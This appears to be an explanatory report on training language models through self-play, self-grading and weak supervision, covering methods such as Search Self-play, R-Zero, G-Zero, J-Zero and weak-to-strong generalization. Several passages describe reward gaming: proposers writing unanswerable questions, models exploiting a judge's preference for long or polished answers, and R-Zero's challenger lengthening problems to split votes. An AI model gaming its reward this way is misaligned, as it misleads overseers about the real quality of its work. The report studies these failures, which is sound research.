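Existing software might be another source of variety. Induction Labs, a start-up, claims to have trained a model on experience the model gathered by exploring a computer terminal, where a user types commands and the machine responds. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026), the method reached up to five times more diverse states and used no human-supervised data in that stage of training. The article also reports that the resulting model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol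 on a benchmark of terminal simulation. The company's claims cover only one stage of training and one narrow test, and a specialised model can beat a general one on such a test without being more capable overall. Companies founded on learning without human data also have a commercial interest in such results.

### Questions about the world

A system can check its answer about what a program does by running the program, but a system that practises on questions such as who wrote a book or where a politician was born needs a record of the facts. In *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), the model could search a copy of Wikipedia from 2018.

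Each round starts with an answer, such as a person's name, taken from public training sets. The model, as proposer, searches Wikipedia for facts connected with the answer and writes a difficult question that leads to it. The question is used only if the model can answer it from the documents the proposer found, mixed with four unrelated ones. The model, as solver, then tries to answer the question with no documents provided, doing its own searches. A language model judges whether the solver's answer matches the original. The model is rewarded as solver for a correct answer and as proposer when the solver fails.

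Without the check with documents, the proposer would do best by writing questions with no right answer. The unrelated documents prevent questions that make sense only to a reader who has the proposer's sources. If the proposer had found five biographies, for example, it could ask "Who is the earliest-born individual?", which a reader with those five pages could answer easily and nobody else could. On three benchmarks of general questions, the average score was 49.5 without the check, 58.5 with it and 60.0 with the four unrelated documents added. Adding seven unrelated documents gave a lower score than adding four.

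Search Self-play raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model's average score over seven benchmarks from 22.3 to 48.7. Some of that gain must come from the base model learning to answer questions at all, so it overstates the method's benefit. The instruction-tuned version rose from 41.5 to 49.5, and a model that another team had already trained for search rose from 53.9 to 55.7. For the instruction-tuned model, training only the solver gave 44.2 and training only the proposer gave 41.7. When the proposer didn't improve, the solver soon got about 90% of the proposer's questions right, and its scores on two outside tests then began to fall.

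Lu and colleagues describe the method as needing no supervision. Nobody wrote questions or graded answers for it, but people had written the encyclopedia and compiled the sets that supplied the answers. The practice also taught the model to find what Wikipedia contained in 2018, whether or not the information was true or is still current.

### Starting without human text

The language models in the experiments so far all began as base models trained largely on human writing, so the experiments leave open whether self-play could replace that writing or only build on it. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* by training two networks from random parameters with no human text.

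The first network, the generator, writes programs in a tiny programming language whose basic instructions move along a row of memory cells, add or subtract one, repeat a step, and read or print a number. In principle, a program in this language can compute anything a computer can. Every string of instructions runs and produces something. For example, a program that sets a cell to 1 and then repeatedly prints it and adds 2 produces 1, 3, 5, 7, 9. The numbers range from 0 to 255, the possible values of one byte, the unit in which computers store text, pictures and sound.

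The second network, the learner, is trained to predict the next byte of each program's output, as a language model predicts the next token. It does not receive the programs themselves.

The difficult part is deciding which programs the generator should write. Rewarding programs whose output is hard to predict doesn't work, because the hardest output of all is random noise, and there is nothing in it to learn. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward output that would teach the learner more of the kind of thing it has been learning:

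reward = |∇L(y) · P(θ_half − θ_now)|

Here θ_now is the learner's current parameters and θ_half is its parameters halfway through its training so far, so their difference represents what it has learned recently. The gradient, ∇L(y), gives the direction and strength with which a new output *y* would change the parameters, and P adjusts the scale of each parameter. An output earns little reward if the learner has already mastered it, because it would barely change the parameters, or if it is noise, because it would change them in directions unrelated to past progress.

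By round 512, the generator had found programs that produce Fibonacci-like sequences (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, and so on) and geometric, quadratic and cubic ones. Cowsik and colleagues found no such programs among 164 million chosen at random.

They then tested the learner on real data without any further training. The score is the average number of bits it needs per byte, so lower is better, and guessing all 256 values with equal probability costs 8. These are the results for groups of four small models, each with a million parameters:

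| Test data | Trained on the generator's programs | Trained on random programs |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 7.75 |
| Small photographs | 5.96 | 7.83 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 7.09 |
| Human DNA | 2.29 | 3.02 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

A network that had never been trained on text, images or music could predict all three better than chance, and the generator's training accounts for most of the improvement. The predictions are still poor in absolute terms. An ordinary file-compression program such as gzip compresses long English texts to roughly 3 bits per byte. The small models' DNA score reflects how the file is written more than anything about biology. The file uses only eight symbols, capital and small letters for the four bases, and the small letters mostly come in long runs. A predictor that used only this pattern and guessed among the four bases at random would need little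 more than 2 bits per byte.

Cowsik and colleagues put more weight on the trend. As they used more computing power, with models of up to 24 million parameters, the loss *L* on each kind of data followed a curve of the form

L = E + A·C^(−α)

where *C* is the computing power, *E* is a floor the loss never goes below, and *A* and α are constants fitted to the results. For web text α was 0.123, which means that ten times the computing power removes about a quarter of the distance to the floor. Published values for models trained directly on text are between 0.048 and 0.099. For photographs the value was 0.066 or 0.145, depending on the order in which the file lists the colours, against published values of 0.065 to 0.10. For DNA it was 0.435, far above the published range of 0.01 to 0.06. These values describe how quickly a model approaches its own floor. They don't mean that the zero-data models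 predict text as well as models trained on text, whose floor should be lower.

The learner also gained some ability to infer a task from examples. Given pairs of numbers followed by their sums, it first guessed common values, then copied numbers it had just seen. After about four examples it got part of each sum right, and after eight it could get the whole sum right.

Other results show what human input would contribute. Training on strings from randomly generated grammars, which people designed to have the nested structure of language, worked better than self-play on text and code but worse on pictures, music and speech. Starting ordinary training from the self-play model instead of from random parameters reduced the real data needed to finish learning by about 28% for photographs and 35% for recorded sounds. However, most of the model's advantage in accuracy had gone by the end of training,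 and these savings don't account for the computation used in self-play.

Cowsik and colleagues explain the results by dividing what a model learns into universal structure, such as repetition, counting and nesting, and contingent information, the particular facts of one world. Self-play can produce universal structure from computation alone, but it can't produce contingent information. Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026) reports the same caveat from the researchers. The data-processing inequality would lead one to expect this limit. A network trained only on the output of abstract programs may quickly detect a recurring word in a text, but it can't have learned that Paris is in France.

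The experiment wasn't entirely free of human input either. The researchers used real text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, but not to train the networks. They picked the reward formula after trying several, and added to the programming language shortcuts that human programmers often use. The largest models were also more than a thousand times smaller than the larger Olmo 3 model, and nobody knows whether the trend would continue at that size. The experiment is good evidence that some of what models now get from human text can come from elsewhere, though how much is still unclear.

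### Checking proofs beyond human ability

None of these experiments with language models produced a system that surpassed the best people, as AlphaZero did at chess. To do that, a system needs a verifier, such as a proof checker in mathematics, that still works when the answers are beyond human ability.

A mathematician normally writes a proof for other mathematicians, who fill in the obvious steps and look for gaps. This checking can fail when a proof is long. When Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, the referees spent four years on it and could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and his collaborators then rewrote the proof in a formal language, in which a computer can check every step, and finished in 2014.

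Lean is now a widely used language of this kind. A proof in Lean is a kind of computer program, and a small, fixed piece of software accepts it only if each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and whether or not any person could follow it. AlphaProof used Lean in training much as AlphaZero used the rules of chess.

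In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not made public. Many come with formal proofs in Lean, so a reader can know that the argument is valid without following it. The rest still need a reader who can find mistakes. OpenAI warned that these results could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). If a proof is too long or too strange for the available experts, its status may stay uncertain until a person or an AI system formalises it.

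Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, but a reader still has to check that this is the statement the mathematician had in mind. If someone translating a conjecture accidentally requires a number to be both greater than 10 and less than 5, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about that number, because no such number exists. Checking a statement usually takes far less work than checking a proof, but it requires knowing what people meant. AI models can do the translation, as they did for many of AlphaProof's practice problems. Their translations are often good enough for training, because a proof of the wrong statement is still valid practice, but not for someone who wants to know whether the original conjecture is true.

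Lean also does not assess whether a theorem is worth proving. It would accept proofs of any number of trivial statements like 2 + 2 = 4. AlphaProof's practice problems came from mathematics that people had already found interesting.

Nearly everything people supplied to these systems was stock, and once training was running the software needed almost no flow.

| System | Human text or examples | Who set the problems | What decided whether an answer was good |
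|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | None | People chose the game; self-play produced the positions | The rules and scoring of the game |
| Absolute Zero | A base model trained on human text and code; one trivial program | The model, in three formats that people designed | Python |
| SPADE | A pretrained model; 15,000 documents for each version | The model, within categories that people chose | Code the model wrote, after automatic checks |
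| Search Self-play | A pretrained model; Wikipedia; answers from public training sets | The model, working back from those answers | A language model that compared answers |
| Zero-data pretraining | None to learn from; real text and DNA to choose settings | The generator, in a language that people designed | The actual next byte for the learner; a formula people chose for the generator |
| AlphaProof | About 100,000 human formal proofs | People, with models translating and varying the problems | Lean |

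## Experiments in which the model grades itself

Lean can check a proof and Python can run a program, but neither can assess whether a letter of condolence is any good. Most of what people ask of a language model is more like the letter. Career advice, a short story, a housing policy and a kitchen layout all have many acceptable versions, and which one is better depends on what the people concerned want. Software can check parts of such work, such as whether a story stays under 500 words. Results sometimes show whether the work was good, but a housing policy takes years to produce them, and by then much else has changed.

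Developers first filled this gap with human raters, through RLHF. Since 2022, researchers have tried replacing some or all of the raters with AI models, often with the model they are training.

### Judging against written principles

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to train a harmless assistant without asking people which answers were harmful. The researchers started with a model that had been trained with RLHF only to be helpful. When a user asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers had the model criticise its answer for anything unethical, dangerous or illegal, and rewrite it. In the new answer, the model warned that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

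In the next stage, that model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and an AI model chose the one that better followed a written principle. These choices replaced human ratings of harmlessness. The rest of the procedure was ordinary RLHF.

The method removed human labels for harm, at a time when RLHF typically used tens of thousands of human labels. It still relied on human ratings of helpfulness, about ten principles written by the researchers, and harmful requests that hired workers had composed to provoke bad answers. The principles are far shorter than the labels were, but they set the criteria the AI judge uses. Bai and colleagues said they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and that a wider group of people should revise them.

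Hired workers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels for harm. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because these workers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas the workers who supplied the earlier labels had often rewarded evasive ones.

Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding models in 2024. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes these models as judging their own outputs to produce the preference data for their next round of training. The model writes several answers to a request, scores them, and learns to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest. This process uses no human ratings but still starts from an outside set of requests.

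When a model grades its own answers, no other judge corrects its preferences. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) warns that such a model can reinforce its own biases. For example, a model that overrates confident prose will pick its most confident-sounding answers, learn to write more like them, and then give the results high marks.

### Putting the answer to a vote

Mathematics problems usually have one short answer, so a model can compare its own attempts and pick the most common answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) bases a training method on this, using two copies of the same base model. One copy, the challenger, writes problems, and the other, the solver, answers each one ten times. The solver's most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.

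The challenger earns most when the solver's answers are evenly split:

reward = 1 − 2|p̂ − ½| − repetition penalty

Here p̂ is the share of the ten answers that match the pseudo-label. The repetition penalty is the share of the batch that closely resembles the problem, and the reward never falls below zero. Before the penalty, the reward is 1 if five answers match, 0.6 if seven match, and 0 if all ten match. The solver then trains on the problems where between three and seven answers matched. Its reward is 1 for giving the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.

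In Absolute Zero, Python worked out the right answer. In R-Zero nothing does, so the method depends on the majority being right.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each attempt is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The majority of 11 attempts is right about 75% of the time, the majority of 101 about 98%, and the majority of 1,001 almost always. Training the model to give the majority answer then raises its accuracy on that question from 60% to nearly 100%. Like the chess models that played at low temperature, the model improves without learning new facts.

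Suppose a car drives to a town at 30 miles an hour and returns by the same road at 60. Its average speed is 40, because it spends twice as long on the slow leg, but 45 is a tempting answer. If the model answers 40 with probability 0.4 and 45 with probability 0.6, the majority of 11 attempts is right only about 25% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 2%. More attempts make the majority less accurate because they all come from the same model, and each is more likely to be wrong than right. A typical set of ten attempts, with six for 45, also passes R-Zero's filter, so R-Zero would train the solver to answer 45.

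Whether voting helps therefore depends on how many questions are of each type. R-Zero's design makes the mix worse because it rewards the challenger most for problems that split the vote, where the majority answer is least reliable. VentureBeat reported that the pseudo-labels used to train the solver were right 79% of the time in the first round and 63% by the third, judged against a strong outside model.

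Huang and colleagues tracked the average score on mathematics tests for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 base models:

| Parameters | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, and every model later lost some of it. The largest model went longest before declining, which led Huang and colleagues to conclude that size delays the decline without preventing it. Three small models provide little evidence about how a model hundreds of times larger would behave.

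The gains look real. After three rounds, R-Zero beat Absolute Zero on the mathematics tests by 3.5 points with the 4-billion-parameter model and by one point with an 8-billion-parameter model, although Absolute Zero had practised only on code. Two models derived from Meta's Llama improved less, by 2 to 3 points.

Voting has had similar results with images. In *V-Zero* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote multiple-choice questions about some 9,000 unlabelled images, mostly of geometry problems, and voted on the answers. A 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 49.9 to 51.9 over two rounds, slightly above the 50.8 it reached with human-written questions and answers for the same images. A 3-billion-parameter model's score peaked after one round.

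One possible fix is to compare answers from more than one model. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for problems on which several variants of the solver disagree. Disagreement can reveal a mistake that only one variant makes, but not a misconception they all share.

### What a few thousand human examples bought

Another fix is to add back some human data. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used R-Zero's method but added about 2,300 or 11,600 examples (1% or 5%) from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers mined from the web. The challenger received up to five of these examples before writing each problem, and the solver trained on the added examples alongside the synthetic problems.

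These are the average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. General-Reasoner is a model that another team trained on the whole collection.

| Training | Qwen3, 4 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| With 1% of the examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| With 5% of the examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner (all the examples) | 54.3 | 56.0 |

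The larger model did as well with a twentieth of the human data as with all of it, but with the smaller model, that twentieth closed less than half of the gap between R-Zero and General-Reasoner.

Yu and colleagues attribute R-Zero's decline to drift, in which the model's biases get into its pseudo-labels, the next round of training strengthens those biases, and no outside input corrects them. The problems also become more alike, because the challenger keeps returning to familiar material. When the team reran R-Zero, a measure of variety based on pairs of neighbouring words fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps.

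The measure later recovered, but this was because R-Zero's problems had become extremely long, and longer text contains more different word pairs. The extra length also made the problems harder to answer, so the challenger could split the vote without writing problems that required deeper reasoning. When human examples were included, the problems stayed about the same length, kept their variety and still became harder.

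The human examples probably explain only part of the improvement. Yu and colleagues also gave the challenger a short warm-up and changed the method for selecting the solver's problems. Undoing either change lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's mathematics score by 1.9 points, more than half of its 3.4-point lead over R-Zero.

The human material can also be documents rather than questions with answers. SPICE, a system whose challenger writes problems from a large collection of documents, scored 51.4 and 55.4 on the same tests, close to the results with human examples. SPADE's games also stayed varied only when their designer had documents to read. In all of these cases, the human material came from an existing stock.

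When Yu and colleagues drew the examples from a single subject, the model usually improved most in that subject, though examples from mathematics helped in many subjects. Developers could therefore choose examples to keep a self-training model focused on the subjects they care about.

### Rewarding hints that change the answer

Voting only works when answers can match, so it can't be used for open-ended writing such as a letter of condolence. For these tasks, a second language model usually judges the answers, as in Olmo 3's training for open-ended chat. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use neither voting nor a judge in *G-Zero*. They argue that a model can't improve beyond what its judge can recognise, and that it may learn to exploit the judge's bias toward long or neatly formatted answers.

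In G-Zero, a proposer writes a request and a short hint. One of the examples in its instructions asks for a resignation email to a manager, with a hint to open with thanks for specific experiences and to offer help with the transition. A generator writes an answer *a* to the request *q* without seeing the hint *h*. The program then measures how much less probable the generator finds its own answer once it has read the hint:

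δ = (1/T) Σ [log π(aₜ | q, a₁…aₜ₋₁) − log π(aₜ | q, h, a₁…aₜ₋₁)]

Here π is the probability the generator gives to each token, and *T* is the number of tokens in the answer. A hint that makes no difference gives a δ of zero. The proposer's reward is δ minus penalties for long hints and repeated requests. The generator answers each request again with the hint and learns to favour the hinted answer over the unhinted one.

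The researchers discarded the half of the pairs with the largest δ, partly because a very large shift can mean that the hint revealed the answer. Among the pairs they kept in one round, δ averaged between 0.04 and 0.06 depending on the type of task, which means the hint made each token of the original answer about 5% less probable on average.

The weakness is that δ measures any change, including one for the worse. A hint to fill the email with grievances would also make the original answer less probable. Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the generator can fall short of the best possible one, but the limit grows with the errors from pairs in which the hinted answer was not better. The formula provides no way to count such pairs, so the method is as vulnerable to a biased verifier as the regression models were.

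They ran two rounds on two models with 8 billion parameters each. The average score over seven measures rose from 34.0 to 35.4 for a Qwen3 base model, and from 42.8 to 43.9 for a Llama 3.1 model already tuned to follow instructions. These gains are small, and although the method is meant for open-ended work, Qwen3 improved on one mathematics competition, from 7.2 to 12.4, but not in conversation. Its win rate in conversation ended at 8.5%, down from 8.9%, while Llama's rose from 24.1% to 27.9%.

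Huang and colleagues conclude that their results open the way to systems "completely independent of human ground truth". G-Zero already meets that description in a narrow sense, since its two rounds of training used no human answers or ratings. But both models had learned from human text what a good email looks like, and Meta had tuned the Llama model further. In the proposer's instructions, the researchers also listed types of task, limited mathematics to about one request in six, gave two worked examples and asked for a hint that leads to a "noticeably better response". That last request matters a great deal because the reward formula does not distinguish better responses from worse ones.

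The team relied on human standards again when it measured the results. The mathematics problems had known answers, and people had written the rules for the instruction-following test. Huang and colleagues also used these tests to choose among several ways of filtering the pairs, and kept the one with the most balanced scores. For conversation, a much larger Qwen3 model was instructed to compare each answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo and pick the better one from a human perspective. That grader played no part in the training, but the evidence that conversation improved depends on how good the grader's judgement is.

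### A judge that trains with the others

J-Zero brings back the judge but tries to remove the ceiling by training the judge too. The judge gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, which is the solver's reward. The challenger earns more when the solver does badly:

reward = 1 − average score − repetition penalty

If the judge learned from its own scores, it would have the same problem as a self-rewarding model. Chu and colleagues instead label pairs of answers by how the models produced them. In one type of pair, the solver and the challenger answer the same request, and the solver's answer counts as better because only the solver has practised answering. In the other, the solver writes one answer in a single attempt and another in pieces. For a family trip to Paris, it would deal separately with flights, hotels, activities and restaurants, and the challenger would combine the results. The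 combined answer counts as better. The judge *J* then trains to make this loss small:

loss = −log σ(J(better) − J(worse))

The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1, so the loss is large when the judge ranks the pair in the wrong order.

The labels are guesses about which procedure works better, and Chu and colleagues checked them against Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. In the first round, Claude agreed with 88% of the labels that favoured the solver over the challenger. This later fell to about 66% as the requests became harder for both. Claude agreed with only 21% of the first-round labels for the combined answers. The solver was too weak to handle the pieces well, so most of those labels trained the judge to prefer the worse answer. Agreement on these labels passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70–80%.

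The system improved anyway. Chu and colleagues ran ten rounds and reran the two earlier methods for comparison. These are the results for Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters:

| Method | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks | When progress stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.9 | 9.6 | |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 | After round 2 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 | After round 2 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 | After about round 3 |
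| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 | Still improving at round 10 |

With 8 billion parameters, J-Zero raised the two scores from 50.7 to 58.6 and from 13.2 to 23.4.

This is the best evidence so far that a self-grading system can keep improving for more than a few rounds. The judge also improved on a separate test of judging, where its accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on the hardest comparisons, those in which the better answer is the plainer one. That is encouraging because self-grading would be expected to reinforce biases such as a preference for polished answers.

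The judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing model already trained on preferences that people and AI systems had selected together, although Chu and colleagues describe the whole process as self-evolution "from zero data". The version of J-Zero that never updated this judge achieved about 70% of the full system's overall gain. Most of what the solver learned could therefore have come from preferences the judge had already learned, and further training of the judge added the rest.

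The gains were also smaller for a model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters improved by only 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones. Part of the Qwen3 base models' large improvement probably came from learning ordinary assistant behaviour.

AI models also graded all the open-ended tests. A Qwen model compared the answers given to general requests, and Google's Gemma 4 assessed the creative writing. Their scores are evidence that J-Zero's stories and advice improved by the standards of other language models, but no people graded them.

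## Whether human judgement still helps once the AI is better

Adding human grades might have made the scores for J-Zero's stories and advice more accurate, even if the AI models that graded them were more accurate than any person. A worse judge can correct a better one if they make different mistakes, and working out how much the worse judge can help is a standard problem in statistics.

### Averaging a better judge with a worse one

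Suppose an AI system and a person each estimate the price a house will fetch. Neither is biased, so over many houses their errors average zero. The AI's errors have a standard deviation of σ_A, the person's have a larger one of σ_H, and ρ is the correlation between them. If the final estimate gives the person a weight of *w* and the AI a weight of 1 − w, the variance of its error is

V(w) = (1 − w)²σ_A² + w²σ_H² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Aσ_H

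and the weight that makes this smallest is

w\* = (σ_A² − ρσ_Aσ_H) / (σ_A² + σ_H² − 2ρσ_Aσ_H)

*Forecast combinations* (2022) traces this method to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. With the best weights, the combination is never worse than the better judge alone, because the other judge's weight can be set to zero.

If the person's error variance is four times the AI's and their errors are independent, the best weight on her estimate is 0.2, and the combined estimate has 20% less variance than the AI's alone. If her error variance is a hundred times the AI's, the best weight is about 0.01 and the reduction is about 1%. As long as their errors are independent, her input helps less as the AI improves but still helps slightly.

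Correlated errors can eliminate the gain from averaging. In the first case, a correlation of 0.25 cuts the gain from 20% to about 6%, and a correlation of 0.5 cuts it to zero. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) shows that, in general, averaging helps only if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller error size to the larger. When the person's error variance is a hundred times the AI's, that ratio is 0.1. Language models are trained on human writing and probably share some human misconceptions, so a correlation of 0.1 would not be surprising.

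Above that threshold, the best weight on the human estimate is negative. If the person's error is always twice the AI's, an AI estimate of £310,000 and a human estimate of £320,000 imply a true price of £300,000. But this only works if someone knows very precisely how the errors are related.

A fixed weight also ignores what either judge knows about a particular case. An estate agent who has visited a house may have smelled damp that no record mentions, so her estimate may be better for that house even if the AI's are better on average. (If the question is whether she would like to live there, her answer is more than a second estimate.)

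One way to use such knowledge is to weight each judgement by how confident the judge is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, developed a statistical model that combines the judgements of people and machine classifiers in this way. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the method to language models and estimates the human–machine correlation from data.

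Suppose an AI answers 100 questions. It is confident about 80 of them and gets 98% of those right, but it gets only 58% of the other 20 right, so its overall accuracy is 90%. A person who is right 70% of the time could raise overall accuracy to about 92% by answering those 20 instead. But if those 20 are hard for people too, and she gets only 55% of them right, her help slightly lowers overall accuracy.

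Choosing between human and AI answers can improve on the AI's accuracy by at most the percentage of questions that the AI gets wrong and people get right. That figure was 8.9% in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which collected judgements from over 420 participants. Choosing by confidence added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. The paper attributes this small gain to the low maximum, but the method also achieved less than a twentieth of the possible gain, so the confidence scores must have been poor at identifying the questions where people could help.

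In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI check facts in AI-written answers. Combining their ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone. They also gave the human raters an AI assistant. Raters relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only its search results and evidence. This fits the formula, because a person who copies the AI's verdict also copies its errors.

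### When a person makes the final decision

In practice, a person usually combines the two judgements by looking at the AI's suggestion and then deciding. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To average results from different scales, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23).

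The average conceals opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One group of researchers tested several tasks with the same design and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
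| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The participants who judged hotel reviews could have scored 73% by accepting every AI answer, so they must have overruled the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust it.

The comparison with the better performer is slightly biased against the human–AI teams, because the better performer is chosen after the scores are in and may have been lucky. The experiments also cover a narrow range of teams. In over 95% of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain (*g* = 0.19), but it is based on only 34 results and could be due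 to chance.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers and found a similar pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that included the AI's score on its own, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35). Teams did better when people and the AI handled different parts of the task, though the analysis can't establish that this was the cause. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the data may contain mistakes.

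### Human and computer chess teams

Chess players worked with programs stronger than themselves well before language models existed. In eight "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, entrants could play alone, enter a program, or form a "centaur", a team in which a person consulted a program and chose the moves. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaurs consistently finished first, although the programs were already superhuman. Centaur players said it was important to know their program's strengths and weaknesses.

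Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated such teams with two neural networks. Maia imitates human players rated about 1900, a strong amateur level. Leela learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. When Maia and Leela preferred different moves, a "manager" program chose between them. These are the shares of points won against a third program when Maia and Leela were about equally strong, counting a draw as half a point:

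| Player or manager | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team managed by a strong chess engine | 0.48–0.50 |
| Team managed by a network trained on this pair | 0.54 |
| Team managed by an "oracle" that simulated the rest of the game against the actual opponent | 0.80 |

The strong engine was a far better player than either team member, Maia or Leela, but it was not the best manager. It evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, although Maia and Leela would be playing the later moves.

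The researchers then paired Maia with three versions of Leela, each stronger than the last, against stronger opponents. With the first version, the engine and the trained network still chose well enough to beat Leela alone. With the other two they did not, although the oracle still gained by choosing Maia's move on rare but important occasions. So a much weaker player may still sometimes have the better move, but the realistic managers failed to choose it often enough to help. It is also unclear whether Maia's human style mattered, because an oracle that can foresee the opponent's replies might have gained as much from a second engine's suggestions.

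In modern correspondence chess, players have days to consider a move and may consult engines. Of the 136 games in the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship, 119 were draws, and human error decided some of the others, according to a report on Slashdot. In the forum discussion *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a former high-ranking player argues that people still contribute by looking for opening-book mistakes that engines can't easily spot and by comparing several engines whose weaknesses they know.

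The draws don't settle whether people still help, because two teams that both benefited from a person would also tend to draw with each other. A match between a person using an engine and the same engine playing alone on the same hardware would be better evidence. If people still add strength, the advantage is probably much smaller than in 2005.

### A weaker teacher and a stronger student

A person can also help a stronger system by training it. RLHF does this, but it relies on raters who can tell good answers from bad ones. To study what happens when they can't do so reliably, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of the human raters and a large one in place of the superhuman system. The experiment has three steps:

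1. Train the small model, the teacher, on correct answers, and have it label new examples. Some of its labels are wrong.
2. Train the large model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (copy's score − teacher's score)

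If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 75% and the copy 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the copy. A student that only imitated its teacher would recover none of it.

Students nearly always outperformed their teachers, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest students from OpenAI's GPT-4 family often recovered over half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% when they were close in size to their teachers, but recovered near zero with the smallest teachers. When predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, as RLHF requires, students usually recovered only about 10%.

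A student can outperform its teacher because it learned much of what it needs in pretraining, and the teacher's labels mainly show it which task to do. Burns and colleagues also found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did. With unlimited training data, however, a student should learn to imitate its teacher perfectly and so do no better than it, much as the estimates in Yi and colleagues' regression ended up at the verifier's centre.

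To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method depends on the student being right when it disagrees with the labels, because, like R-Zero's voting, it would also strengthen any misconception the student holds confidently.

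Using a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one, helped with chess puzzles but not with predicting human preferences.

Later theory is consistent with these results. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the student's performance depends mainly on the quality of the teacher and the training objective, and that too much training on weak labels is harmful. It also proves that in regression, under certain assumptions, the student beats the teacher by at least the amount they disagree, so disagreement under those assumptions is a sign of improvement.

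The small model may be a misleading substitute for a human supervisor. GPT-4 had already been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks well, but a superhuman answer might not resemble anything in a future model's training data. A future model may also have learned to reproduce human errors easily, while GPT-4's training did little to teach it the errors of a small language model. Burns and colleagues acknowledge both problems, which suggest that supervising a superhuman model would be harder than supervising GPT-4 was in their experiments.

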